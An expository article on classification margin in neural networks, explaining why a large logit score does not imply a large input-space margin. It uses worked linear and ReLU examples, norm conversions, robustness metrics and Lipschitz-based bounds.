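# Classification margin as a measure of robustness, and why a large score does not imply a large margin

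## Background: logits, scores and decision regions

The classification margin is the radius of the largest ball around an input on which a classifier's answer stays correct. It measures robustness, a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone alters the input slightly, because no alteration smaller than the margin can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The margin is hard to compute for a modern neural network. The score is easier to compute because it requires only running the network and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the correct class. However, a large score does not necessarily mean a large margin, because the relationship between the two depends on how the classifier turns inputs into outputs.

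### From an input to a predicted class

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. For a greyscale picture these are pixel brightnesses, so a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, is a point $x$ in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier maps that point to one number per class. These raw numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for $C$ classes, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) describes a deep network as a chain of layers. Most layers take weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer takes weighted sums to produce the logits.

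Most networks then apply the softmax function, which turns logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_C}}$$

People often read the softmax outputs $p_i$ as probabilities, or as the classifier's "confidence". Softmax preserves the order of the logits $z_i$, so it never changes the predicted class. It also depends only on the differences between logits, since $p_i / p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. A logit gap of 2 makes one class about 7.4 times as probable as another, whatever the two logits are.

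A classifier assigns a class to every point in input space, which divides the space into decision regions, one for each class (a region may consist of several separate pieces). The decision boundary between regions is the set of inputs where the top two logits tie. In logit space, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, since it lies on the hyperplane $z_i = z_j$. In input space it can curve in complicated ways, because the network maps inputs to logits nonlinearly. Sokolić and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network, plotting the same samples and boundary in input space and at the network's output.

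### The score

For an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the score is

$$s(x) = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j.$$

If it is positive, the classifier labels the input correctly. If it is negative, another class has the highest score, and if it is zero, the correct class ties with another for the highest score.

The size of the score is harder to interpret. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every logit by ten. Every score becomes ten times as large, and the softmax confidence in the winning class rises everywhere. But the largest logit is still the largest, so every input keeps its class and every boundary stays where it was.

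Papers in this field use the terms "margin" and "score" inconsistently. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) uses "margin" for an output gap and measures it from the predicted class instead of the correct one. That quantity can never be negative, so a confidently wrong answer gets a large value. Sokolić and colleagues call the gap a "score", but they compute it from softmax outputs and multiply it by $\sqrt{2}$. Softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1, so this score is bounded, unlike one computed from logits. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, note that margins in the output space and in the input space are very different despite their similar names, and that the output version is the conventional one.

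### Small changes to an input

A change to an input $x$, called a perturbation, is a vector $\delta$, and the altered input is $x + \delta$. The distance between the two inputs is the size of $\delta$, which is usually measured with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|$.

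Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the norm, so a statement about robustness means little without a specified norm. Take an MNIST image with brightnesses between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under both the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 has $\ell_\infty$ size 0.25 but $\ell_2$ size 7, because $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gives a different class. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*,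 which reprints the pictures, gives the classifier's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The two photographs look the same to a person. The problem persists, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes defences against attacks on machine learning as largely empirical and limited, adopted because they seem to work in practice rather than because anyone has proved that they do.

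The panda example also shows that a confident output offers little reassurance. The altered image is very close to the original but on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and the network classified it with higher confidence than it did the original photograph.

### The linear classifier, worked in full

In a linear classifier, an exact formula connects the differences between logits to the input's distances from the decision boundaries. Such a classifier has no hidden layers, and each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$.

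Take an input where class $i$ leads class $j$ by the gap $g = z_i - z_j$, which is positive. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes the gap by exactly $(w_i - w_j) \cdot \delta$, wherever the input started. To reach the tie, this change has to equal $-g$. Among all moves of a given Euclidean length, the one that closes the gap fastest points directly against $w_i - w_j$, and it closes $\|w_i - w_j\|_2$ of the gap per unit of length. So the shortest move that produces a tie has length

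$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}.$$

With more than two classes, each rival class adds one flat boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the resulting decision region as a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. The distance from an input to the edge of the region is the distance to the nearest face, which is the smallest $d_{ij}$ over all rivals $j$.

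Here is an example with two input coordinates and three classes:

- class A has weights (4, 4) and constant 0
- class B has weights (1, 0) and constant 5
- class C has weights (4, 3) and constant −1

At the input (2, 1), the logits are 12 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C. If A is the correct class, the classifier is right and the score is 2, the logit for A minus the logit for C.

| Rival | Logit gap | $\ell_2$ norm of weight difference | Euclidean distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
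|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The runner-up is C, but the nearest boundary is with B. Softmax gives B a probability of only 0.6%, against 12% for C, yet a move of length 1 reaches the boundary with B. The move (−0.6, −0.8) takes the input to (1.4, 0.2), where A and B tie at 6.4 and C scores 5.2. The gap to B is larger than the gap to C, but it closes five times as fast when each is measured along its own shortest path. The nearest tie between A and C is at distance 2, at (2, −1), where B already scores higher than both. So even in a linear classifier, the runner-up that determines the score may not be the class that determines the margin.

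The last column of the table uses a different norm in the denominator. When the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ size is limited, every coordinate can change by the full amount at once, each in the direction that most reduces the gap. If each coordinate changes by $\varepsilon$ in this way, the gap shrinks by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of $w_i - w_j$, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weight differences. For A and B, this norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71.

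Elsayed and colleagues prove that, for any norm used to measure perturbations, the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference. The dual norm of a vector $a$ is the largest value of $a \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ with norm at most 1. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other.

This change of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have average absolute value $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, since its effects in different coordinates mostly cancel. They tested worst-case perturbations on logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier,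 trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the ordinary images and 99% after a worst-case shift of 0.25 per pixel. The worst-case shift can be computed exactly for a linear model, so this result shows that nearly all of the images were either within 0.25 of the boundary or already on the wrong side, even though the classifier was accurate on the ordinary images.

### Functional and geometric margins

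The distinction between an output gap and a distance is older than deep learning. Ng and Ma (2019) explain it for two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, from a Stanford machine learning course. The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The functional margin of an example is the output value $y(w \cdot x + b)$. Dividing it by $\|w\|_2$ gives the geometric margin, which is the example's distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side.

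To connect this with logits, let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and $b$ the difference between their constants. The functional margin is then the score. With only A and B from the example above, $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, so at the input (2, 1) the functional margin is 5 and the geometric margin is 5/5 = 1. Doubling $w$ and $b$ to $(6, 8)$ and $-10$ raises the functional margin to 10, but it also doubles the norm of $w$, so the geometric margin is still 1.

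This is why support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers, fix the scale of the weights before maximising the margin. An SVM finds the boundary that is farthest from the closest training examples. Maximising the smallest functional margin without fixing the scale would have no solution, because for any boundary that separates the classes, scaling up the weights raises the functional margin without limit and leaves the boundary unchanged.

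One remedy is to insist that $\|w\|_2 = 1$, so that the two margins coincide. Ng and Ma explain that this constraint is awkward for standard optimisation software, because the vectors of length 1 form a curved surface and not a convex set. SVMs use the freedom of scale in another way. They require the smallest functional margin on the training set to equal 1. The smallest geometric margin is then $1/\|w\|_2$, and making it large is the same as making $\|w\|_2$ small:

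$$\min_{w,b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y(w \cdot x + b) \geq 1 \text{ for every training example.}$$

Software can solve this problem efficiently. The examples that meet the constraint with equality are the support vectors, which lie closest to the boundary. If (2, 1) were one of them, the boundary between A and B would have weights (0.6, 0.8) and constant −1. This is the same line as before, and (2, 1) has a functional margin of 1 and a distance of 1 from it.

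### What a nonlinear network takes away

The results above hold because, in a linear classifier, a given move changes the gap by the same amount wherever it starts. This is no longer true once a network has hidden layers. The last layer is still linear, so the formula still applies there, but it gives a distance between outputs of the last hidden layer, not between images. How far the image itself has to move depends on all the earlier layers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the decision region is in general no longer a polyhedron. In their survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, Guo and Zhang (2021) say that an analytic expression for a deep network's margin is very challenging, if not impossible, to derive.

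A linear approximation of a network can find a direction that changes its prediction, but it is much less clear that it can reliably estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and a single step computed from a linear approximation, at 0.25 per pixel, fooled one of their networks on 89.4% of MNIST test images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by finding where a network changes from one linear piece to the next along a line through input space. An image and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and the network was more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in random ones.

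For a linear classifier, $\|w_i - w_j\|$ is the maximum rate at which the score gap between classes $i$ and $j$ can shrink as the input moves, and it is the same for every input. In a nonlinear network, this rate depends on the input and can change on the way to the decision boundary, so no single weight norm converts the score gap into a distance.

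## The margin: the largest ball around an input that keeps its class

Since the linear formula does not carry over to deep networks, the margin needs a definition in terms of inputs and classes alone. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$, Sokolić and colleagues define it as

$$\gamma_d(x, y) = \sup\{a : d(x, x') \le a \implies g(x') = y \text{ for all } x'\}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

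- $g$ is the classifier, which assigns a class to every input.
- $d$ is a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two inputs, such as Euclidean distance.
- $x'$ stands for any input, including $x$ itself.
- $a$ is a candidate radius. It qualifies if every input within distance $a$ of $x$ gets class $y$.
- $\sup$, the supremum, is the smallest number that no qualifying radius exceeds.

The margin is the radius of the largest ball centred on $x$ that lies inside the decision region of the correct class. The definition does not involve logits, so rescaling them does not change the margin.

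Sokolić and colleagues introduced the definition for training samples, to help bound how much worse a network does on new data. It applies, though, to any input whose correct class is known.

### The smallest change that alters the class

The margin is also the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

$$\gamma(x, y) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : g(x + \delta) \ne y\}.$$

To see why, let $r$ be the right-hand side. Any radius $a$ smaller than $r$ qualifies, because no perturbation of size $a$ or less changes the class. If $a$ is larger than $r$, it does not qualify, because some perturbation smaller than $a$ changes the class. So $r$ is the supremum of the qualifying radii.

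In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a classifier $\varepsilon$-robust at an input if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around that input. They define the margin as the largest such $\varepsilon$.

An adversarial example at distance 0.4 from an input proves that the margin is at most 0.4, and a certificate for radius 0.1 proves that it is at least 0.1.

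This margin has several names. Ngnawé and colleagues mostly write "input space margin" and list "minimum distortion" and "robust radius" as alternatives. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses "local robust radius". The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses "input margin", and calls the score the "class margin" or "logit margin".

### Details on which definitions differ

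The ball has to be centred on the input. In the three-class example above, the region of class A is an endless wedge, so it contains balls of any radius, but the input (2, 1) has a margin of only 1 because it is near the edge. Some work uses balls with other centres. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) takes a point on the decision boundary and fits the largest possible ball that touches the boundary there and lies inside one of the adjoining regions. The radius of that ball measures how sharply the boundary bends, not how close a particular input is to it.

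The margin is defined as a supremum because of ties. Around (2, 1), every radius below 1 qualifies. The ball of radius exactly 1 contains the point (1.4, 0.2), where A and B tie, so whether 1 qualifies depends on how the classifier breaks ties, but the supremum is 1 either way. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) counts a tie as an error, so the smallest successful perturbation ends exactly on the boundary. The tie rule changes the margin only in unusual cases, such as when the score drops to zero and then rises again without going negative.

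The margin of a misclassified input has to be set by convention. Zero is the natural value, because even a ball of radius zero contains the input itself, which already has the wrong class. Ding and colleagues use zero, as does *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), instead use the negative of the distance to the nearest boundary, like the geometric margin of an SVM. They interpret that distance as how far the input must move for the prediction to become correct. With more than two classes this is slightly optimistic, since the region across the nearest boundary may belong to another wrong class.

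Ngnawé and colleagues and Zhao measure the distance to any change in the *predicted* class, regardless of the correct class. For a correctly classified input, this makes no difference. For a misclassified one, the distance is positive and gives the radius within which the wrong prediction stays the same. This definition requires no label, so it also works for new inputs after deployment. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the two versions different names. Their "adversarial loss" at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that are wrong or can become wrong within $\varepsilon$, and their "margin loss" is the share whose prediction can change within $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the adversarial loss is the ordinary error rate and the margin loss is zero.

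Finally, definitions differ on whether the perturbed input must be a valid image. Sokolić and colleagues consider only balls within the input space, which could be the set of images with brightnesses between 0 and 1. Ngnawé and colleagues let $\delta$ be any vector of real numbers. Suppose a classifier's predicted class depends on one pixel and changes at brightness 1.2. An input with brightness 0.9 has a margin of 0.3 if any real number is allowed, but an infinite margin if brightness must stay between 0 and 1. Restricting the inputs never lowers the margin, because it can only remove candidates for the nearest error.

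### The margin cannot change faster than the input moves

Fix a class $y$ and let $N$ be the set of all inputs that the classifier does *not* assign to $y$. The margin of $x$ is its distance to $N$, the infimum of $\|x - z\|$ over all $z$ in $N$. Distances to a set obey a simple limit. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ of class $y$, and any $z$ in $N$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\gamma(x, y) \le \|x - z\| \le \|x - x'\| + \|x' - z\|.$$

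This holds for every $z$ in $N$, so it also holds for those that bring $\|x' - z\|$ as close as possible to its infimum, which is the margin of $x'$. Hence $\gamma(x, y) \le \|x - x'\| + \gamma(x', y)$. Swapping $x$ and $x'$ gives the same inequality in the other direction, and together they say

$$|\gamma(x, y) - \gamma(x', y)| \le \|x - x'\|.$$

If an image has a margin of 0.5, every image of the same class within distance 0.2 of it has a margin of at least 0.3. This is true for any classifier, whether it is linear or a deep network with a highly curved boundary.

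The margin can fall by at most the distance the input moves, but the score has no such limit. On the shortest path from (2, 1) to the boundary with B, the margin falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1. The score, which is the gap between the logits of A and B, falls from 5 to 0 on the same path, and would fall from 50 to 0 if the logits were multiplied by ten. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which uses the word "margin" for the score, notes that an ordinary network may have a much larger score at an input than a network built to change slowly, and that this score may still fall to 0 within a far smaller distance.

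### Choosing the distance

A margin is a distance in a particular metric, which people choose according to the changes they want to guard against. Zhao treats the norm as part of the specification of robustness. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, for example, suits many tiny changes spread over all coordinates. Neither it nor the $\ell_2$ norm perfectly models what people notice. Göpfert and colleagues argue that no norm could, because whether a person sees a change depends on the image being changed.

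A third option is distance along a data manifold, a curved surface within input space on which natural inputs are assumed to lie. Sokolić and colleagues describe how to measure margins this way. The geodesic distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the surface. Two opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the circle. Since a path is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, a margin measured along the manifold is at least as large as the Euclidean margin over the same inputs.

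Nobody has an exact description of the surface on which natural photographs lie, so researchers approximate it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) approximates it with the internal features of a robust network, to study methods that edit an image until its class changes. Two existing methods often produced images that were close to the original in $\ell_2$ distance but far from it in every perceptual distance tested. A small $\ell_2$ distance therefore does not guarantee that the edited image still looks natural.

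#### Converting between norms

For a perturbation with $d$ coordinates,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left side is an equality when only one coordinate changes, and the right side when all of them change by the same amount. It follows that an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$ fits inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$, and that an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r/\sqrt{d}$ fits inside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $r$. For the margins of the same input this means

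$$\gamma_\infty \le \gamma_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\gamma_\infty.$$

A 32 × 32 colour image has three brightness values per pixel, so $d = 3072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such images in ten classes, has customary perturbation sizes. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Here is what each guarantees in the other norm:

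- An $\ell_\infty$ margin of 8/255, or about 0.031, guarantees an $\ell_2$ margin of only 0.031.
- An $\ell_2$ margin of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009. That is 2.3 steps of an 8-bit colour channel, not 8.
- To guarantee an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 8/255, the $\ell_2$ margin would have to be about 1.74.

Neither of the usual balls contains the other. The $\ell_2$ ball allows a change of 0.5 in a single value, 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ ball allows. But the $\ell_\infty$ ball allows the whole image to change by an $\ell_2$ distance of 3.5 times the $\ell_2$ ball's radius.

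A radius in one norm generally can't be reused as a radius in another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has certificates in $\ell_2$ but an attacker's budget in $\ell_\infty$, and warns that a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.05 does not cover an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The budget has to be multiplied by the square root of the number of features to get the required $\ell_2$ radius, which is 0.2 for 16 features. Covering an $\ell_2$ ball with an $\ell_\infty$ box can be just as wasteful. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training networks with provable robustness, points out that a method that works with boxes has to replace an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 with all images with brightnesses between 0 and 1. The ball allows any one value to change by 1, so a box that contains it must allow every value to change by 1 at the same time.

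For a linear classifier with two classes, changing the norm only rescales the margins. Göpfert and colleagues show that the ratio between the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ margins is the same for every input, so the inputs have the same order under both norms. A curved boundary can change that order. In one of their examples, the boundary is the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the points (0, −0.9) and (1.21, −0.46) lie below it. Their $\ell_2$ margins are 0.9 and 1, but their $\ell_\infty$ margins are 0.9 and 0.71, so the second point is more robust under $\ell_2$ and the first is more robust under $\ell_\infty$.

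#### How large a margin can be

The data also limit what margins are possible. Take two correctly classified inputs from different classes. Their balls cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two classes at once, so the two margins together cannot exceed the distance between the inputs. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in several collections:

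| Dataset | Smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance | Smallest $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 |

In the closest pair of traffic signs, at least one image must have an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.035 (about 9/255) or less. The corresponding limit for MNIST is 0.44. Risse and colleagues conclude that $\ell_\infty$ robustness of 0.3 is reasonable to expect on MNIST but impossible on the traffic signs. These limits come from the closest pairs, so most images could have larger margins.

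### From one input to a dataset

A classifier has one margin for each test input, and there are several ways to summarise them. The minimum margin is the smallest of them. The average margin is their mean. Robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with a margin greater than $\varepsilon$, since those are the ones that stay correct under every perturbation up to that size. (This takes the margin for the correct class, with misclassified inputs at zero or below.)

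Ngnawé and colleagues used the last of these facts to check their margin estimates. For each of their robustly trained networks, they calculated the share of test images that the network classified correctly with an estimated $\ell_\infty$ margin above 8/255. They then compared this share with the network's robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, as measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

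The summaries can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust. Here are invented margins for two classifiers, P and Q, on the same five inputs:

| Classifier | Margins | Minimum | Average | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.75, 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |

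P has a larger minimum margin and higher robust accuracy at 0.2, while Q has a larger average margin and higher robust accuracy at 0.5. Both classify all five inputs correctly, so their ordinary accuracy is the same.

The ranking of real networks by robustness can also change with the perturbation size. Risse and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, including one trained on attacked images (adversarial training) and one trained to minimise a provable upper limit on its worst-case loss. At an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the higher robust accuracy, 62% against 57%. At 4/255 it had the lower, 32% against 43%, and at 8/255 it had 8% against 27%. They also prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no sizes in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at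 every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second.

To fix this, they plot the robust error for all perturbation sizes, which they call a robustness curve. Its height at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with margins of at most $\varepsilon$, so the curve shows the whole distribution of margins. This was not common practice, and they found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for a single size. Using a single size can also lead to a kind of overfitting, in which training pushes the boundary just past the chosen $\varepsilon$ and no further. The curves of two of the networks they examined, trained on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images, change slope at about the size used in training.

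### Average against minimum

Wu and Yu argue that the average margin is a better indicator of robustness than the minimum. The minimum depends only on the input closest to the boundary, so it can grow while the margins of nearly all other inputs shrink. They observed this in a logistic regression trained to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, which are linearly separable. During training, the minimum margin rose towards the value an SVM would reach, while the average margin fell sharply in the early epochs and kept falling, as most of the images ended up closer to the boundary. Wu and Yu do not think the two must always conflict, and mention highly symmetric datasets as an exception.

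The logistic regression is the clearest evidence, since the distances in a linear model are exact. Their results for deep networks are harder to interpret. For a standard convolutional network on MNIST, they report an average $\ell_2$ margin of 1.01 and a robust accuracy of 87.5% against attacks of size 2. These figures are inconsistent, because if 87.5% of the margins were above 2, the average would be at least 1.75. Either the attack missed many adversarial examples or the estimate of the average was too low.

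A few very large margins can dominate the average. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same class has no decision boundary, so every input of that class has an infinite margin and the average is infinite, although the classifier is useless. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) make this objection to a closely related measure, the average certified radius, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the class that a base network gives most often. The share of votes for that class yields a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the margin of the voting classifier. Researchers often compare methods by the average of these radii.

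With noise of standard deviation 1, raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average radius as raising the share on a hard input from 0% to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the highest average radii did worse on hard inputs than plain training with noise. They then built a method that focused on easy inputs, partly by discarding hard ones during training, and it achieved the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at the time.

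One defence is to cap the margins. Wu and Yu, and Ding and colleagues, both train networks to increase the average margin but stop rewarding a margin once it reaches a set size. Wu and Yu apply this cap to an estimate of the margin in the network's last hidden layer. Choosing a cap still means choosing a perturbation size, because the average of margins capped at $c$ equals $c$ times the average robust accuracy over perturbation sizes from 0 to $c$. In the table above, Q has the higher average without a cap, but with a cap of 0.4, P has an average of 0.32 and Q has 0.27.

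## How sensitivity to the input links score and margin

The score measures how far the correct class leads, and the margin measures how far the input can move before the correct class loses that lead. The margin depends on both the score and the rate at which the lead can shrink as the input moves. In a deep network this rate varies across input space, but an upper limit on it guarantees a minimum margin for a given score.

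### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

Let $f(x)$ be the list of logits for an input $x$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. The entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is the rate at which logit $z_k$ changes as input coordinate $x_i$ changes. An MNIST classifier has ten classes and 784 input pixels, so its Jacobian has 10 rows and 784 columns. Moving the input by a very small $\delta$ changes the logits by approximately $J(x)\,\delta$.

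The spectral norm of the Jacobian is the largest factor by which it can stretch a move:

$$\|J\|_2 = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\|Jv\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

For a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight matrix at every input. In the earlier example with three classes, its rows are (4, 4), (1, 0) and (4, 3), and its spectral norm is about 7.57. A move of length 1 in the direction (0.76, 0.66) changes the logits by that full amount, mostly by raising A's logit by 5.6 and C's by 5.0, but the gap between A and C grows by only 0.66. The spectral norm limits the change in all the logits taken together, which can be much larger than the change in the gap between two of them.

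A Lipschitz constant limits the stretching between any two inputs in a set, even if they are far apart. The function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on a set if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the set. The constant is global if the set contains all inputs, and local if it is a smaller region, such as a ball around one input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, also defines a local constant at a single point by shrinking the region around it. Where $f$ is differentiable, that constant is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the point. On a convex set, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the smallest valid $L$ is the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the set.

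Some functions have no global Lipschitz constant. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the two logits are $x^2$ and 1. The Jacobian has entries $2x$ and 0, so its norm is $2|x|$, which grows without limit. On the interval from 1 to 5, though, the norm is at most 10, so $L = 10$ is a local Lipschitz constant. Transformers use self-attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the sensitivity of self-attention can grow with the size of the input, so it too has local Lipschitz constants but no global one.

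### From a score to a guaranteed margin

When an input moves from $x$ to $x + \delta$, each short stretch of the path changes the logits by the Jacobian at that place times the step. Sokolić and colleagues add up these changes to get an exact formula for the total:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \bar{J}\,\delta, \qquad \bar{J} = \int_0^1 J(x + t\delta)\,dt.$$

Here $\bar{J}$ is the average Jacobian along the segment. In the example with logits $x^2$ and 1, the input $x = 3$ has logits 9 and 1, so if the first class is correct, the score is 8. The nearest tie is at $x = 1$, so the margin is 2. Between $x = 3$ and $x = 1$, the derivative of the first logit falls steadily from 6 to 2, with an average of 4. Multiplying this average by the move of −2 gives a change of −8, which reduces the score to 0.

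For a general network, the argument runs as follows:

1. The gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ is $u_j \cdot f(x)$, where $u_j$ is the vector with 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The length of $u_j$ is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$.
2. A move $\delta$ changes this gap by $u_j \cdot (\bar{J}\delta)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that change is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\bar{J}\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$.
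3. The norm of an average is never larger than the largest norm that goes into it. So $\|\bar{J}\|_2$ is at most $L$, the largest Jacobian norm in a ball that contains the whole segment.
4. If the class changes, the gap to some rival has dropped to zero or below. Every gap started at the score $s(x)$ or higher, so the move must satisfy $s(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$.

Rearranging this gives the link between score and margin:

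$$\gamma(x, y) \ge \frac{s(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ also has a geometric meaning. The smallest change that closes a gap of $s$ between two logits lowers the larger by $s/2$ and raises the smaller by $s/2$, which moves the logit vector a distance of $s/\sqrt{2}$. Since the logits move at most $L$ times as far as the input, the input must move at least $s/(\sqrt{2}L)$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove the same inequality for a global Lipschitz constant.

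With a local constant, the ball has to be large enough to contain the nearest error, so its radius depends on the unknown margin. To avoid this circularity, choose any radius $R$ and let $L_R$ be the largest Jacobian norm in the ball of that radius. Any error inside the ball is at least $s/(\sqrt{2}L_R)$ away, and any error outside it is more than $R$ away, so

$$\gamma(x, y) \ge \min\left(R,\; \frac{s(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L_R}\right).$$

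The guaranteed margin depends on the choice of $R$. For the input 3 in the example above, the true margin is 2 and $L_R = 2(3 + R)$. A radius of 0.5 guarantees a margin of 0.5, and a radius of 0.75 guarantees 0.75, but a radius of 2 guarantees only 0.57 because the larger ball includes places where the first logit is steeper.

### Four bounds, from the tightest to the loosest

The largest Jacobian norm in a ball is hard to compute for a deep network, so Theorem 4 of Sokolić and colleagues gives four lower bounds on the margin. Each is weaker than the one before, but its denominator is generally easier to compute. The four bounds are below, with their values for a small network. They use a corrected constant because the published one is too large, as explained later.

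The network has two inputs and two layers. Its hidden units are $\max(x_1, 0)$, $\max(x_2, 0)$ and $\max(x_1 - 5, 0)$. The first logit is the first hidden unit plus four times the third, and the second logit is the second hidden unit. At the input (2, 1), the logits are 2 and 1. If the first class is correct, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the margin is 0.707, the distance to the nearest point where the logits are equal, (1.5, 1.5).

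| Lower bound on the margin | Sensitivity in the example | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ / ($\sqrt{2}$ × largest Jacobian norm within the margin's ball) | 1 | 0.707 |
| $s$ / ($\sqrt{2}$ × largest Jacobian norm over the whole input space) | 5 | 0.141 |
| $s$ / ($\sqrt{2}$ × product of the layers' spectral norms) | 5.83 | 0.121 |
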